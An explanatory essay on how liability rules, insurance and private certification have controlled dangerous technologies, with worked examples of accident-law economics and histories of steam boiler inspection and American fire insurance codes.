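# How liability, insurance and private certification have governed dangerous technologies

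## How liability, insurance and certification act on risk

Liability, insurance and private certification are ways to control dangerous technologies without relying on government inspectors. Under liability law, a court can order whoever caused an accident to pay the victim. An insurer takes on the risk of a loss in exchange for a premium, and often inspects what it covers. A certifier examines a product, plant or firm and states that it meets a written standard. Steam boilers, buildings, electrical goods, ships and factories have all come under one or more of these, sometimes before public regulation began and often alongside it. Insurers and auditors now propose similar schemes for artificial intelligence.

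The owner of a dangerous plant pays for the precautions, but the neighbours suffer much of the damage in an accident. Economists call that damage an external cost. An owner who never has to pay for it has no financial reason to prevent it, and so takes too little care.

The usual test of whether someone takes too little care adds the cost of precautions to the harm still expected once they are in place. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) defines the best level of care as the one that minimizes this sum, which is often not the level that minimizes accidents. In Shavell's example, taking no care leaves expected losses of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected losses to 10, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and reduces them to 8, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

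### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a plant has a 2% chance each year of doing $500,000 of harm to its neighbours, and a precaution costing $4,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) would fall from $10,000 to $5,000 a year. That saving exceeds the cost of the precaution, so the firm should take it. Without liability the firm will not, because the whole saving goes to the neighbours.

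Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The best-known account of what "reasonable" means comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke from her moorings in New York, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to see the leak. To decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for the attendant's absence, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is liable when the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury it would cause (L). The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours,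 so the owner recovered only two thirds of its damages for the sinking.

The Hand formula should compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it *prevents*, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. Read literally, the formula compares the cost of the plant's precaution with the full $10,000 of expected harm, so a firm would be negligent for omitting a $7,000 precaution that prevents only $5,000 of harm. Judges seldom do this calculation. On Shavell's reading, courts weigh risk against burden roughly, usually out of a sense of fairness, and arrive at standards that resemble those the calculation would produce.

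Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the firm took reasonable care. The firm's expected yearly costs under each rule are these:

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $4,000 |
| Negligence | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $9,000 |

The firm does better by taking the precaution under either form of liability. Under negligence, it pays for every accident unless it spends the $4,000 on care, in which case it pays for none. Under strict liability, it pays for accidents either way, but the precaution halves their number. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits Brown with the first proof of this equivalence, in 1973. The proof assumes, among other things, that courts set the standard of care correctly and that the firm can pay the whole award. A firm that cannot is "judgment-proof" and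 has a weaker incentive to take care.

Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also establish what the firm did and what it should have done. Courts can't observe some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A driver who has to pay for every accident they cause therefore has more reason to check it than one who is liable only for provable carelessness.

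The table's right-hand column shows a larger difference, with the careful firm spending $4,000 under negligence and $9,000 under strict liability. The extra $5,000 is the harm that remains even when the firm takes every reasonable precaution, and under negligence the neighbours bear it. This difference can determine whether the firm builds a second, identical plant. If the plant would earn $7,000 a year before these costs, it would leave society $2,000 worse off, because care and expected harm together come to $9,000. Under negligence the firm would still build it, because it counts only its $4,000 of care and sees a $3,000 profit. Under strict liability it would face a $2,000 loss and would not build.

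The care level is how carefully someone does a thing, and the activity level is how much of it they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates the distinction with drivers. Under a negligence rule, a motorist who always drives with due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so he may drive even when he has little reason to. If he drives a taxi, his fares don't cover the pedestrians' injuries, so passengers take too many rides. The problem is larger for blasting, which remains dangerous even when done carefully, than for mowing a lawn.

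Liability rules also affect how victims behave. If drivers must always compensate the pedestrians they hit, pedestrians have less reason to look before crossing. Courts can deal with that by denying compensation to careless victims, but careful pedestrians, who are still compensated, then have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to the right level of activity. The better rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. This favours strict liability for accidents such as plant explosions, where victims could have done little to protect themselves.

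Negligence is the dominant rule in American courts, and Shavell describes strict liability as reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) objects to the courts' further requirement that the activity be uncommon. Both rules are expensive to administer. By several estimates that Shavell cites, lawyers, litigants and courts use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

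### What insurance does to the incentive

Suppose the same firm, strictly liable, buys cover for the full $500,000 from an insurer that charges just enough to meet its expected payouts. If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has taken the $4,000 precaution, it must charge the same premium either way. The firm then gains nothing by taking the precaution, so it doesn't take it, the risk stays at 2% and the premium has to be $10,000. This weaker incentive to avoid a loss that someone else will pay for is called moral hazard.

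The firm also loses, because it pays $10,000 a year for protection that would cost it $9,000 in total if it took the precaution. That wasted $1,000 gives the firm and the insurer a common interest in solving the problem.

The most direct way to restore the firm's incentive is for the insurer to check its precautions. If the insurer can verify a precaution that costs $4,000 and takes $5,000 off the premium for it, the firm has the same incentive to take it as before it bought insurance. Shavell gives the example of a building's fire extinguishers, which an inspector can check. Care in handling flammable materials is much harder to verify.

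Where insurers cannot observe care, they can encourage it by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. This works well when a precaution costs much less than the expected loss it prevents, but does little when the precaution is only just worth taking. Shavell imagines a $10,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 million fire liability from 5% to 1%. A firm with $600,000 of cover still has $400,000 of its own at stake, so the precaution is worth $16,000 to the firm, which therefore takes it. The premium is then $6,000, against $50,000 for full cover and no care. At the plant, the $4,000 precaution removes only one percentage point of risk. The firm would have to carry at least $400,000 of the $500,000 itself before the precaution was worth taking, so insurance could cover at most $100,000.

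An insurer can also use experience rating, which means adjusting each policyholder's premium to its own record of losses instead of monitoring how careful it is. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, show that in the standard model the prospect of a higher premium makes policyholders more careful only when insurers are still learning which of them are the bad risks. If insurers already know how risky each policyholder is, they learn nothing new from an accident, and competition keeps them from charging more afterwards. Experience rating is also limited in practice when accidents are rare. A plant with a 2% yearly chance of an accident has one every fifty years on average, so its claims record will be blank for most of that time whether or not its managers are careful.

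Firms buy liability insurance under a negligence rule because courts and employees make mistakes. In theory, without those mistakes, a careful firm would owe nothing and need no policy, and it would not pay $10,000 to insure its own carelessness when it could take enough care for $4,000.

Moral hazard is easy to confuse with adverse selection, the tendency of the worst risks to buy the most cover when insurers cannot tell risks apart. Parra and Winter separate the two by timing, because adverse selection arises from what policyholders already know when they sign and moral hazard from what they do afterwards. If half of all plants have a 1% yearly chance of the $500,000 accident and half have a 3% chance, an insurer that cannot distinguish them charges everyone $10,000. The safer plants expect losses of only $5,000, so some will go without cover. As they leave, the average risk among the rest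 rises, and the premium climbs towards $15,000. Inspecting plants before the policy starts helps with adverse selection, and later visits help with moral hazard, which is one reason inspection is so useful to insurers.

People once doubted whether the law should allow liability insurance at all. The Soviet Union banned it, and some American jurisdictions still forbid insurance against punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award as punishment. Shavell thinks the general objection is mistaken. Under strict liability, victims receive full compensation whether or not the injurer is insured, so insurance protects the injurer without hurting victims. This holds only if the injurer could have paid in full without insurance.

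### Kinds of cover and kinds of insurer

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, as when a factory owner insures the building against fire. Third-party insurance, which includes all liability insurance, covers what the policyholder owes to others. Liability law helps determine which kind of insurer pays for a loss, and the two kinds differ in how well they can reduce the risk.

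If manufacturers of consumer products owe nothing for injuries, the cost falls largely on the victims' health, disability and life insurers, which do not normally know which lawnmower a customer owns, let alone how the maker designed it. If manufacturers are strictly liable, their liability insurers pay, and those insurers collect information on design, quality control and sales volume. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, make this comparison as part of a broader argument that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than government does, a claim that other scholars dispute. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they liken a premium that varies with a firm's care to a tax on risk, because the insurer puts a price on each precaution and the firms that can take it cheaply do so.

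Who owns the insurer also matters. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so members share the cost of a loss at one member's plant and have some reason to insist on inspections and keep reckless firms out. A captive belongs to the firm it insures. *Captive Insurance Companies*, from the US insurance regulators' association (NAIC), calls this essentially a form of self-insurance. It counts about 8,000 captives worldwide, up from roughly 1,000 in 1980, and reports that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one. Moral hazard is slight in a pure captive, since the corporate group covers losses with its own money. But no outsider has money at stake unless the captive passes on some of the risk.

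Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk. It lets a modest insurer cover a plant whose worst accident would otherwise ruin the insurer. Like all insurance, it relies on pooling. Across a thousand unconnected plants, the yearly losses are fairly predictable, even though no one can say which plants will have them. Pooling helps much less with a correlated risk, one that strikes many policyholders at once.

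### Certification

Insurers, buyers and public officials need to know which plants are safe, but most of them cannot find out for themselves. Shavell illustrates the problem with restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. Diners know how risky restaurants are on average but cannot tell which ones are safer. A restaurant that spends money on hygiene therefore cannot charge more for its meals, because customers would go to the cheaper place next door. Since every restaurant is in the same position, poor hygiene persists even though diners would pay for better.

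A certifier sells the missing information by inspecting the kitchen or testing the appliance, then issuing a certificate or mark that the owner can show to others. Customers can then pay more for the safer product, and an insurer can grant its discount without sending its own engineer. An official can accept the certificate in place of a public inspection, or make the certifier's privately written standard binding by citing it in a regulation (incorporation by reference).

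A certificate's value depends on what the holder gains by having it. For the insured plant, the precaution costs $4,000 and earns a $5,000 discount, so proof of it is worth at most $1,000 a year. If an inspection costs more than that, the firm will skip both the inspection and the precaution. Mass-produced goods have a great advantage because one test of a design can serve every buyer, provided the factory keeps making the design it submitted.

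Certification on its own does little to protect people who aren't the firm's customers. Diners care about a restaurant's hygiene because they could get sick themselves, but people who buy goods from a dangerous plant usually don't live near it, and will rarely pay extra to protect those who do. A certificate covering that kind of harm matters mainly because an insurer, a court or an official attaches consequences to it. The certificate must also be accurate, and inspectors have a reason to be lenient when the firm they inspect pays them, as it often does.

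These mechanisms can all work in theory and still change very little in practice. A certified plant may have few accidents because its owner was already careful before certification. Accidents may fall after insurers start inspecting because engineers found better materials in the same years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), written from inside an AI insurance company, proposes judging insurance by whether harm ends up lower than it would have been with markets and liability alone, after allowing for moral hazard. This is a suitable test, and the same kind of comparison applies to certificates and to liability itself.

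## Boiler insurance and the inspection of steam boilers

Steam boilers seldom exploded in the eighteenth century, when few operated above 10 pounds per square inch. Early in the nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and other engineers began using pressures above 30 pounds. By the 1840s British industry had thousands of these high-pressure boilers, often run by people who did not understand them. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) describes a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

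A boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what its plates and seams can hold. The plate may be too weak from the start, and corrosion thins even good plate over time. Scale, the mineral crust that water leaves behind, stops heat from passing into the water, so the metal underneath overheats and softens. Metal over the fire also overheats and softens when the water level drops and leaves it bare. A safety valve should release excess pressure, but valves jammed, and it was not unusual for workers to put bricks on them to raise more steam.

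People rarely blamed owners for boiler explosions. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer, writes in its company history that most people dismissed explosions as "acts of God". In Britain, coroners' juries with no engineering knowledge almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Theories about the cause were often wrong. One held that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this through experiments in the 1830s. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes these experiments as the first scientific research to receive a federal grant.

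### Inspection first, insurance later

In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Firms within 35 miles of the city paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. In return, the association's inspectors visited regularly and wrote reports. They only gave advice, and the association paid nothing if a boiler they had passed blew up. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove any pretext for government inspection.

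Some owners did not join the association because they wanted financial cover as well as inspection. New companies offered both, beginning with the Steam Boiler Assurance Company in 1859. The association's committee objected that insurance would make owners careless (the moral hazard argument). But the association was losing business, and in 1864 it agreed to accept financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded. Bartrip says this was effectively insurance.

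Many British owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, simply to get a cheap inspection. Moral hazard can't have been severe under such a policy, since the owner still bore most of the loss. But the insurer had little to lose, and sometimes did not think an inspection worth the expense. *Steam Boilers*, an 1880 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes an explosion at Halifax of a boiler that had been insured since 1871. Nobody had examined the inside for more than four years. This criticism of the insurers came from the chief engineer of the Manchester association, which competed with them.

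Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in June 1866, combined inspection and insurance from the start. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (Fitch, 1916) gives its early annual prices as 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured, so $4,000 of cover for a two-boiler plant cost $40 to $60 a year.

Those first policies covered the boiler, the machinery and the buildings, so early insurers paid when an explosion wrecked an engine house but generally not when it killed the people inside. For much of the nineteenth century, the British authorities regarded public liability insurance as contrary to public policy. By 1916 Hartford's policies also covered what the owner owed for deaths and injuries.

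### How the contract worked

The insurer began by examining the boiler, sometimes before it left the maker's workshop. The inspector might also do a hydrostatic test, filling the boiler with water and pumping up the pressure to see whether it held. In one surviving report, Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) told a customer that the plates, heads and tubes of two boilers were free from scale, that the bracing was sound and that the seams showed no sign of distress. If the inspector found a defect, the owner had to deal with it or risk losing the insurance. The insurer also set a maximum working pressure, and until the early 1880s Hartford charged more for a higher one.

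Inspectors then came back at intervals. They could check the outside of the boiler while it was running, but the owner had to shut it down for an internal inspection. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that most clients were reluctant to lose the output. His company then had to drop the policy or accept a more limited external examination.

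Refusing cover was the only penalty a British insurer could impose. The same company's chairman told the committee that his company had no power to condemn a boiler. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after the company rejected them, sometimes with disastrous results.

Inspection was the largest item in the insurer's budget. Fitch puts it at about half of all premium income. Commissions and office costs came out of the other half, so claims must normally have taken less than half. He recommends a pricing formula with the same emphasis:

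Premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10NM

Here N is the number of boilers, M is the cover in thousands of dollars and L adjusts for the cost of inspection in different districts. An owner with two boilers and $20,000 of cover would pay $50 towards inspection and overheads and $44 towards expected losses, before the district adjustment.

This money paid for inspections such as those reported in an issue of *The Locomotive*, Hartford Steam Boiler's magazine. In November 1889 the company's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers and examined 3,552 of them inside and out. They reported 8,746 defects, called 681 of them dangerous and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use.

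### Did inspection reduce explosions?

The British figures that Bartrip takes from a parliamentary committee run as follows. Those for the early decades are almost certainly too low.

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 |

Deaths from boiler explosions in Britain were highest in the 1860s, the first full decade in which owners could buy private inspection. Better recording and the spread of steam power explain some of the rise, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. Deaths then fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, while the number of boilers in use kept growing.

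Insurers probably do not deserve most of the credit for that fall. Hiller estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection in 1870, out of 100,000 to 200,000 nationally. If the inspected boilers had initially been as risky as the rest, even perfect inspection could have prevented only about a fifth of explosions.

Insured boilers were probably less risky than the rest to begin with. A witness told the committee that the firms paying for inspection were those with safety-conscious managers, who kept their plant in good order anyway. This is the reverse of adverse selection, and it would make insured boilers look safer even if the inspectors achieved nothing. Insurers' refusal to cover the worst boilers would have the same effect.

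Boilers were also improving. Mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, came into use from 1865, and in the 1870s makers began routinely drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine. Bartrip lists private inspection as one possible cause of the decline, alongside these changes, better medical care and more careful management. He describes the inspectors' safety records as good but does not compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. A fair comparison would require boilers of similar age, design and use.

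The American evidence comes largely from Hartford itself. Its company history reports almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s. Its records for 1880, which Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published in 1881, list 170 explosions and 259 deaths, or roughly one explosion every two days. Explosions were more frequent after 14 years of Hartford's inspections, but there were also far more boilers, and neither figure is adjusted for the number in use.

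Fitch reports that inspection lowers an insurer's losses relative to its premiums, but he gives no figures. He relies instead on the defects Hartford found between 1906 and 1915, about 1.7 million in all, of which about 184,000 were dangerous. I put more weight on the defect counts than on the explosion counts because they at least show that inspectors found real faults in boilers whose owners had chosen to insure.

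Hartford's counts of defects don't measure how many explosions its inspectors prevented. In November 1889 the inspectors found 681 dangerous defects, while *The Locomotive* listed 17 explosions in the whole country, so most such defects cannot have been about to cause an explosion.

### Public inspection on American rivers

Steamboats offer a better test of inspection, although their inspectors were public officials. Under Congress's first steamboat safety act, passed in 1838, federal judges appointed the inspectors. The act gave inspectors no criteria to apply, and their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also used liability, treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners were judgment-proof.

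A second act in 1852 created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and had to test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure. The act limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with.

The historian John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" presented these laws as the remedy for a failed unregulated system. Langlois and colleagues tested that account by estimating the number of explosions per million person-miles travelled on the western rivers. This rate had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852, as equipment and its handling improved. The 1838 act had no detectable effect, but their estimate implies that the 1852 act reduced explosions by about 65%, after allowing for the existing trend and the age and crowding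 of the boats.

Other changes may explain some of that drop. Pumps that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened, became widespread just before 1852. By 1860, the gap between the actual explosion rate and the rate predicted from the earlier trend had also narrowed. Even so, the contrast between the two acts suggests that inspection needs a definite test and an inspector who does not depend on the owner's fee.

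Evidence from railway locomotives supports the same conclusion. Fitch reports that their boilers were mostly uninsured and had a very bad accident record. He adds that explosions fell noticeably after the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, began to control boiler design and inspection, though he had only a year or two of figures.

### Britain's 1882 act

British boiler insurers and inspection societies worked to prevent government inspection. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for public inspection, but withdrew it after insurers lobbied against it. The chairman of the committee that then studied the question belonged to the Manchester association's governing body. The committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that inspection would make owners feel less responsible for safety. It proposed stricter liability instead, under which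 the owner of a burst boiler would have to prove that the cause was beyond his control.

Parliament did not enact that proposal, and the existing law put little pressure on owners. One boilermaker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Under the doctrine of common employment, a worker could not recover damages for an injury caused by a fellow worker's negligence.

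The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could hold an inquiry. It did not require boiler inspections, or the certification of boiler operators that trade unions wanted. Deaths from explosions had already peaked. Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed government action, while covering only a minority of boilers.

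### Brockton and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Much of the building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The insurer counted another 117 injured, while the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) puts the number at 150.

The owner of the boiler that exploded in Brockton had done what boiler insurers asked. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (The Locomotive, 1905) reports that the boiler had been insured and inspected since 1891. Hartford's inspector examined the inside in December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. The boiler then stood idle until the day before the explosion.

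The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlaps the next. Such a crack starts between the two plates, so an inspector cannot see it until it breaks through the metal or reaches a rivet hole. Hartford had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, and did so, but two state inspectors said the same at the inquest. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and blamed the design.

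More frequent inspections would not have solved that problem. An insurer could refuse to cover lap-joint boilers, but owners could then go to a competitor or go uninsured. A construction rule for all new boilers would apply regardless of who insured them or whether they were insured at all.

Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules and in 1907 passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers. According to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015), manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped overcome their objections. The state's rules led to ASME's first national boiler code, the 1914 edition, published in 1915. *Invention & Technology* describes it as the first comprehensive standard for the design, construction, inspection and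 testing of boilers. The code was a private document that became binding where states wrote it into their rules, and it was later at the centre of an antitrust case.

### Insurers as the state's inspectors

States that required boiler inspections needed inspectors, and insurers already employed them. By accepting the insurers' reports, a state avoided paying for a second inspection. Under a 1957 Maine bill, *Legislative Document No. 719*, insurers' "special inspectors" had to meet the state's standards but received no pay or expenses from it, and owners of insured boilers did not have to pay the state's inspection fees.

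Other states have similar arrangements. Under the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, a boiler is exempt from public inspection if an insurer's certified inspector examines it at least once a year and gives the owner written notice of any violations. In Minnesota, the state makes the first inspection. A boiler can then be exempt from later state inspections if it stays insured and is inspected on schedule, among other conditions listed by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. Massachusetts used to let insurers issue the operating certificate. Since May 2012, insurers have sent their findings to the state, which issues the certificate, according to DeLand Gibson's *MA adds step to boiler inspection*.

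These laws address the weakness that British insurers described in 1870. An owner who loses cover must still have the boiler inspected. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 146* also provides for insurers to report when they cancel or refuse cover, so officials can find out which boilers are affected.

Boiler safety therefore improved "without regulators" only in a limited sense. Deaths in Britain fell by more than half with no general system of public inspection, but most boilers had no private inspection in 1870 either, so better construction and management probably explain much of the fall. In the United States, private inspectors came to do a large share of the checking, under laws that made it compulsory and set the standard. That change was slow and uneven. Alabama's boiler safety law dates from 2000, according to the National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors.

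## Fire insurers, safety codes and how private codes became law

Fire was harder for insurers to control than boiler explosions. A boiler inspector could see most of the hazard by visiting one owner, but fire could spread to a carefully run shop from a careless neighbor's. One group of American insurers avoided this problem by covering only factories whose owners agreed to strict precautions. The rest insured ordinary city buildings, and in the 1890s they began to write common rules for sprinklers, wiring and construction. Towns and states later made many of these rules law.

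### The factory mutuals

Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, made it safer from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused. Allen then recruited other mill owners who shared his views on preventing losses, according to *Our history* by FM, the company that descends from the insurer they founded. That insurer, a mutual formed in 1835, accepted only well-protected factories. Allen formed a second mutual in 1848 because, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, one company could not bear the loss of an entire factory.

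Members of the mutuals paid a premium at the start of each term and got back whatever losses and expenses had not used up. For decades they also signed notes promising up to five times the cash premium in an emergency. Edward Atkinson, who had been president of one of the mutuals, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, for 22 years, reports in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) that they had not needed to ask members for extra money since 1850.

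Before 1878 an officer of the company visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy expired. Atkinson introduced quarterly inspections, and the mutuals shared the cost. He also cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet the standard.

The company searched its records for the causes of past fires. Broken lanterns were a leading cause. Nobody sold a safe one at a moderate price, so the company worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop one. Cotton waste soaked in animal oil could catch fire by itself, and in one mill rats had made nests of the oily waste behind the panelling under the roof. Adding one part in three of mineral oil to lard oil prevented the waste from igniting by itself. Some lubricating oils gave off flammable vapour when a bearing ran hot, and the company told their makers that it would warn members not to buy them.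 Several members later said they had saved more on lubricants in two years than their insurance had cost.

Automatic sprinklers became a condition of cover in the 1880s, over the objections of two of Atkinson's colleagues. More than half the mills had them within ten years and nearly all within twenty. Atkinson puts the cost of sprinklers at about 1% of the value they protected, and pumps, pipes and hydrants added at most another 1.5%. His company's premiums in 1878 averaged about 85 cents per $100 of insurance, so a full system cost a mill roughly three years' premiums before refunds.

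Premiums had averaged about $1 per $100 in the company's first year or so. The fall since then was modest, but these figures are deposits before refunds, so they are a poor guide to losses. In 1879 Atkinson had the losses sorted by type of factory. They had used up more than 60% of the premiums from one class and only 10% from another. He raised rates and required better protection where losses were heavy. Paper mills had been among the worst, and their owners changed the roofs and layouts to keep their insurance. During the 1890s the company had no paper-mill loss above $5,000.

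The case that insurers prevented losses is stronger for factory fires than for boilers. Some of the fire insurers' success came from selection, as it probably did with insured boilers, and Atkinson was also writing about his own achievements. But selection does not explain why sprinklers put out fires in mills that would previously have burned down, or why an entire class of factory improved after its owners rebuilt.

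The mutuals prospered and grew to a peak of 42 companies, which had merged into one by 1998, according to the Hagley Library. They did not offer policies in crowded city districts, where Atkinson thought it unsafe to insure because an owner had no control over a dangerous neighbour.

### Stock companies in the cities

Stock companies, which belong to shareholders, competed for city business mainly on price. Dalit Baranoff's *Fire Insurance in the United States* (2008) explains that this was dangerous because a fire that destroyed a whole business district might come only once or twice in a generation, and a company that charged enough to prepare for it lost customers to one that did not. When Chicago burned in 1871, 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there went bankrupt, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what they were owed. Boston's fire a year later bankrupted another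 32 companies.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, founded in 1866, set up local boards to fix uniform rates, but the effort had collapsed by 1870. A second attempt failed after 1873. Local boards run by agents finally succeeded in the 1880s. By then 20 or more companies might share the insurance on one large building, each covering $1,000 or $2,000, and an agent who undercut the others risked losing business from them. No single company had enough at stake to have much reason to send an inspector, but a local board could inspect once for all of them.

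Companies also competed for agents by offering higher commissions. *Fire Underwriters' Associations in the United States* (Riegel, 1916) describes two large regional associations whose main purpose was to equalise these commissions. Commissions gave agents a poor incentive to promote safety, because an agent paid a percentage of the premium earns less when a building becomes safer and its rate falls.

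### How a schedule puts a price on defects

Agents originally set rates from personal knowledge of the neighbourhood. Schedules replaced this judgment with listed charges for specific defects and credits for specific protections. *Fire Insurance Ratemaking* dates the best known, F. C. Moore's Universal Mercantile Schedule, to 1893. Pedoe's *Fire Insurance Rates in Canada* (1937) explains how it worked.

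The starting point was 25 cents per $100 of insurance, for a standard building in a standard city. The rater checked about 30 features of the actual city, such as the size of its water mains and the quality of its building law, and added a charge for each deficiency. The result was the city's "key rate". About 130 further items then determined the rate for an individual building. The charges in this example are invented, but they follow the order of the schedule:

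| Step | Charge or credit, cents per $100 | Rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Standard building in a standard city | | 25 |
| Small water mains, weak building law | +15 | 40 |
| Thin walls | +10 | 50 |
| Open elevator shaft | +10 | 60 |
| Use as a furniture workshop | +30 | 90 |
| Fire appliances in the building | −15 | 75 |
| Dangerous building next door | +10 | 85 |
| Rubbish in the rear yard | +5 | 90 |

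With $20,000 of insurance, this owner pays $180 a year. Clearing the yard saves $10 a year and costs almost nothing, so the owner will probably do it. Enclosing the elevator shaft saves $20 a year. If the work costs $500, it takes 25 years to pay for itself, and the owner will probably leave the shaft open. The building next door also raises the premium, and the owner can do nothing about that.

Pedoe, an actuary, objected that the charges had no statistical foundation. Moore and his colleagues had set them by judgment, aiming only for a total that would cover losses and expenses and leave a reasonable profit. The charge for an open staircase was the same in a well-protected city as in a badly protected one, where such a staircase was presumably more dangerous. Influential groups could also lobby for credits at everyone else's expense. Better records would not have fully solved the problem.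 The actuary Kenneth McIntosh points out that fire rates distinguish among many more kinds of building than the loss statistics can support. Inaccurate charges can lead owners to spend money on the wrong repairs.

Stock insurers also had little money for inspection. Pedoe gives the example of a building with sprinklers, insured for $200,000 at 12 cents per $100. The premium is $240 a year, and a 5% allowance for inspection comes to $12, which is too little to pay for the frequent checks that sprinklers need. Boiler insurers, by contrast, spent about half their premiums on inspection.

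### Common rules for sprinklers and wiring

A credit for sprinklers is useful only if insurers agree on what counts as a proper sprinkler system. In 1895 insurers within a hundred miles of Boston were using nine different standards for the size of sprinkler pipes and the spacing of the heads, so a manufacturer or installer could satisfy one insurer but not another. Representatives of the insurers met to agree on one set of rules, and in 1896 they founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA).

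Wiring had the same problem. Atkinson recalls that early electric lights in mills ran on bare wires, sometimes one directly above another, and caused very frequent fires in the first year. His company's engineers wrote rules for its members, but other bodies wrote their own, and by 1895 the United States had five competing electrical codes. A conference of insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies combined them, and the National Board published the result in 1897 as the National Electrical Code. The NFPA has been responsible for it since 1911. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers also supported, tested the equipment.

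These codes gave electricians instructions for avoiding defects, whereas a schedule only listed what each defect cost the owner.

### Grading whole cities

In February 1904, fire destroyed much of central Baltimore. Firefighters arrived by train from other cities and found that many of their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Insurers were better prepared than they had been in Chicago. Baranoff reports that they paid 90% of the $55 million in claims, and only a few Maryland insurers failed.

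The National Board responded by sending engineers to study the water supply, fire department and buildings of large cities. In 1905 it published a model building code for cities to adopt. That year its engineers warned that San Francisco was likely to suffer a catastrophic fire, and in April 1906 an earthquake started fires there that burned for three days. From 1916 the Board used a standard schedule to grade cities and towns.

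City grading dealt with part of the problem of the dangerous neighbour. No single shopkeeper will pay for a larger water main, because most of the benefit goes to others. But a better main lowers the key rate for every insured building in town, so taxpayers have a shared reason to pay for it. The practice continues under the Insurance Services Office's *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule* (2012), in which a community cannot rise above the lowest class, Class 10, unless it has a legally organised fire department with one person in charge and a defined territory.

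### Did stock insurers reduce city fires?

Riegel credits the insurers, arguing that measuring the hazard properly is itself one of the strongest deterrents to poor construction. Even Atkinson, who described the older style of underwriting as "betting that bad risks will not burn", thought stock companies had made great progress in Boston in the 1890s.

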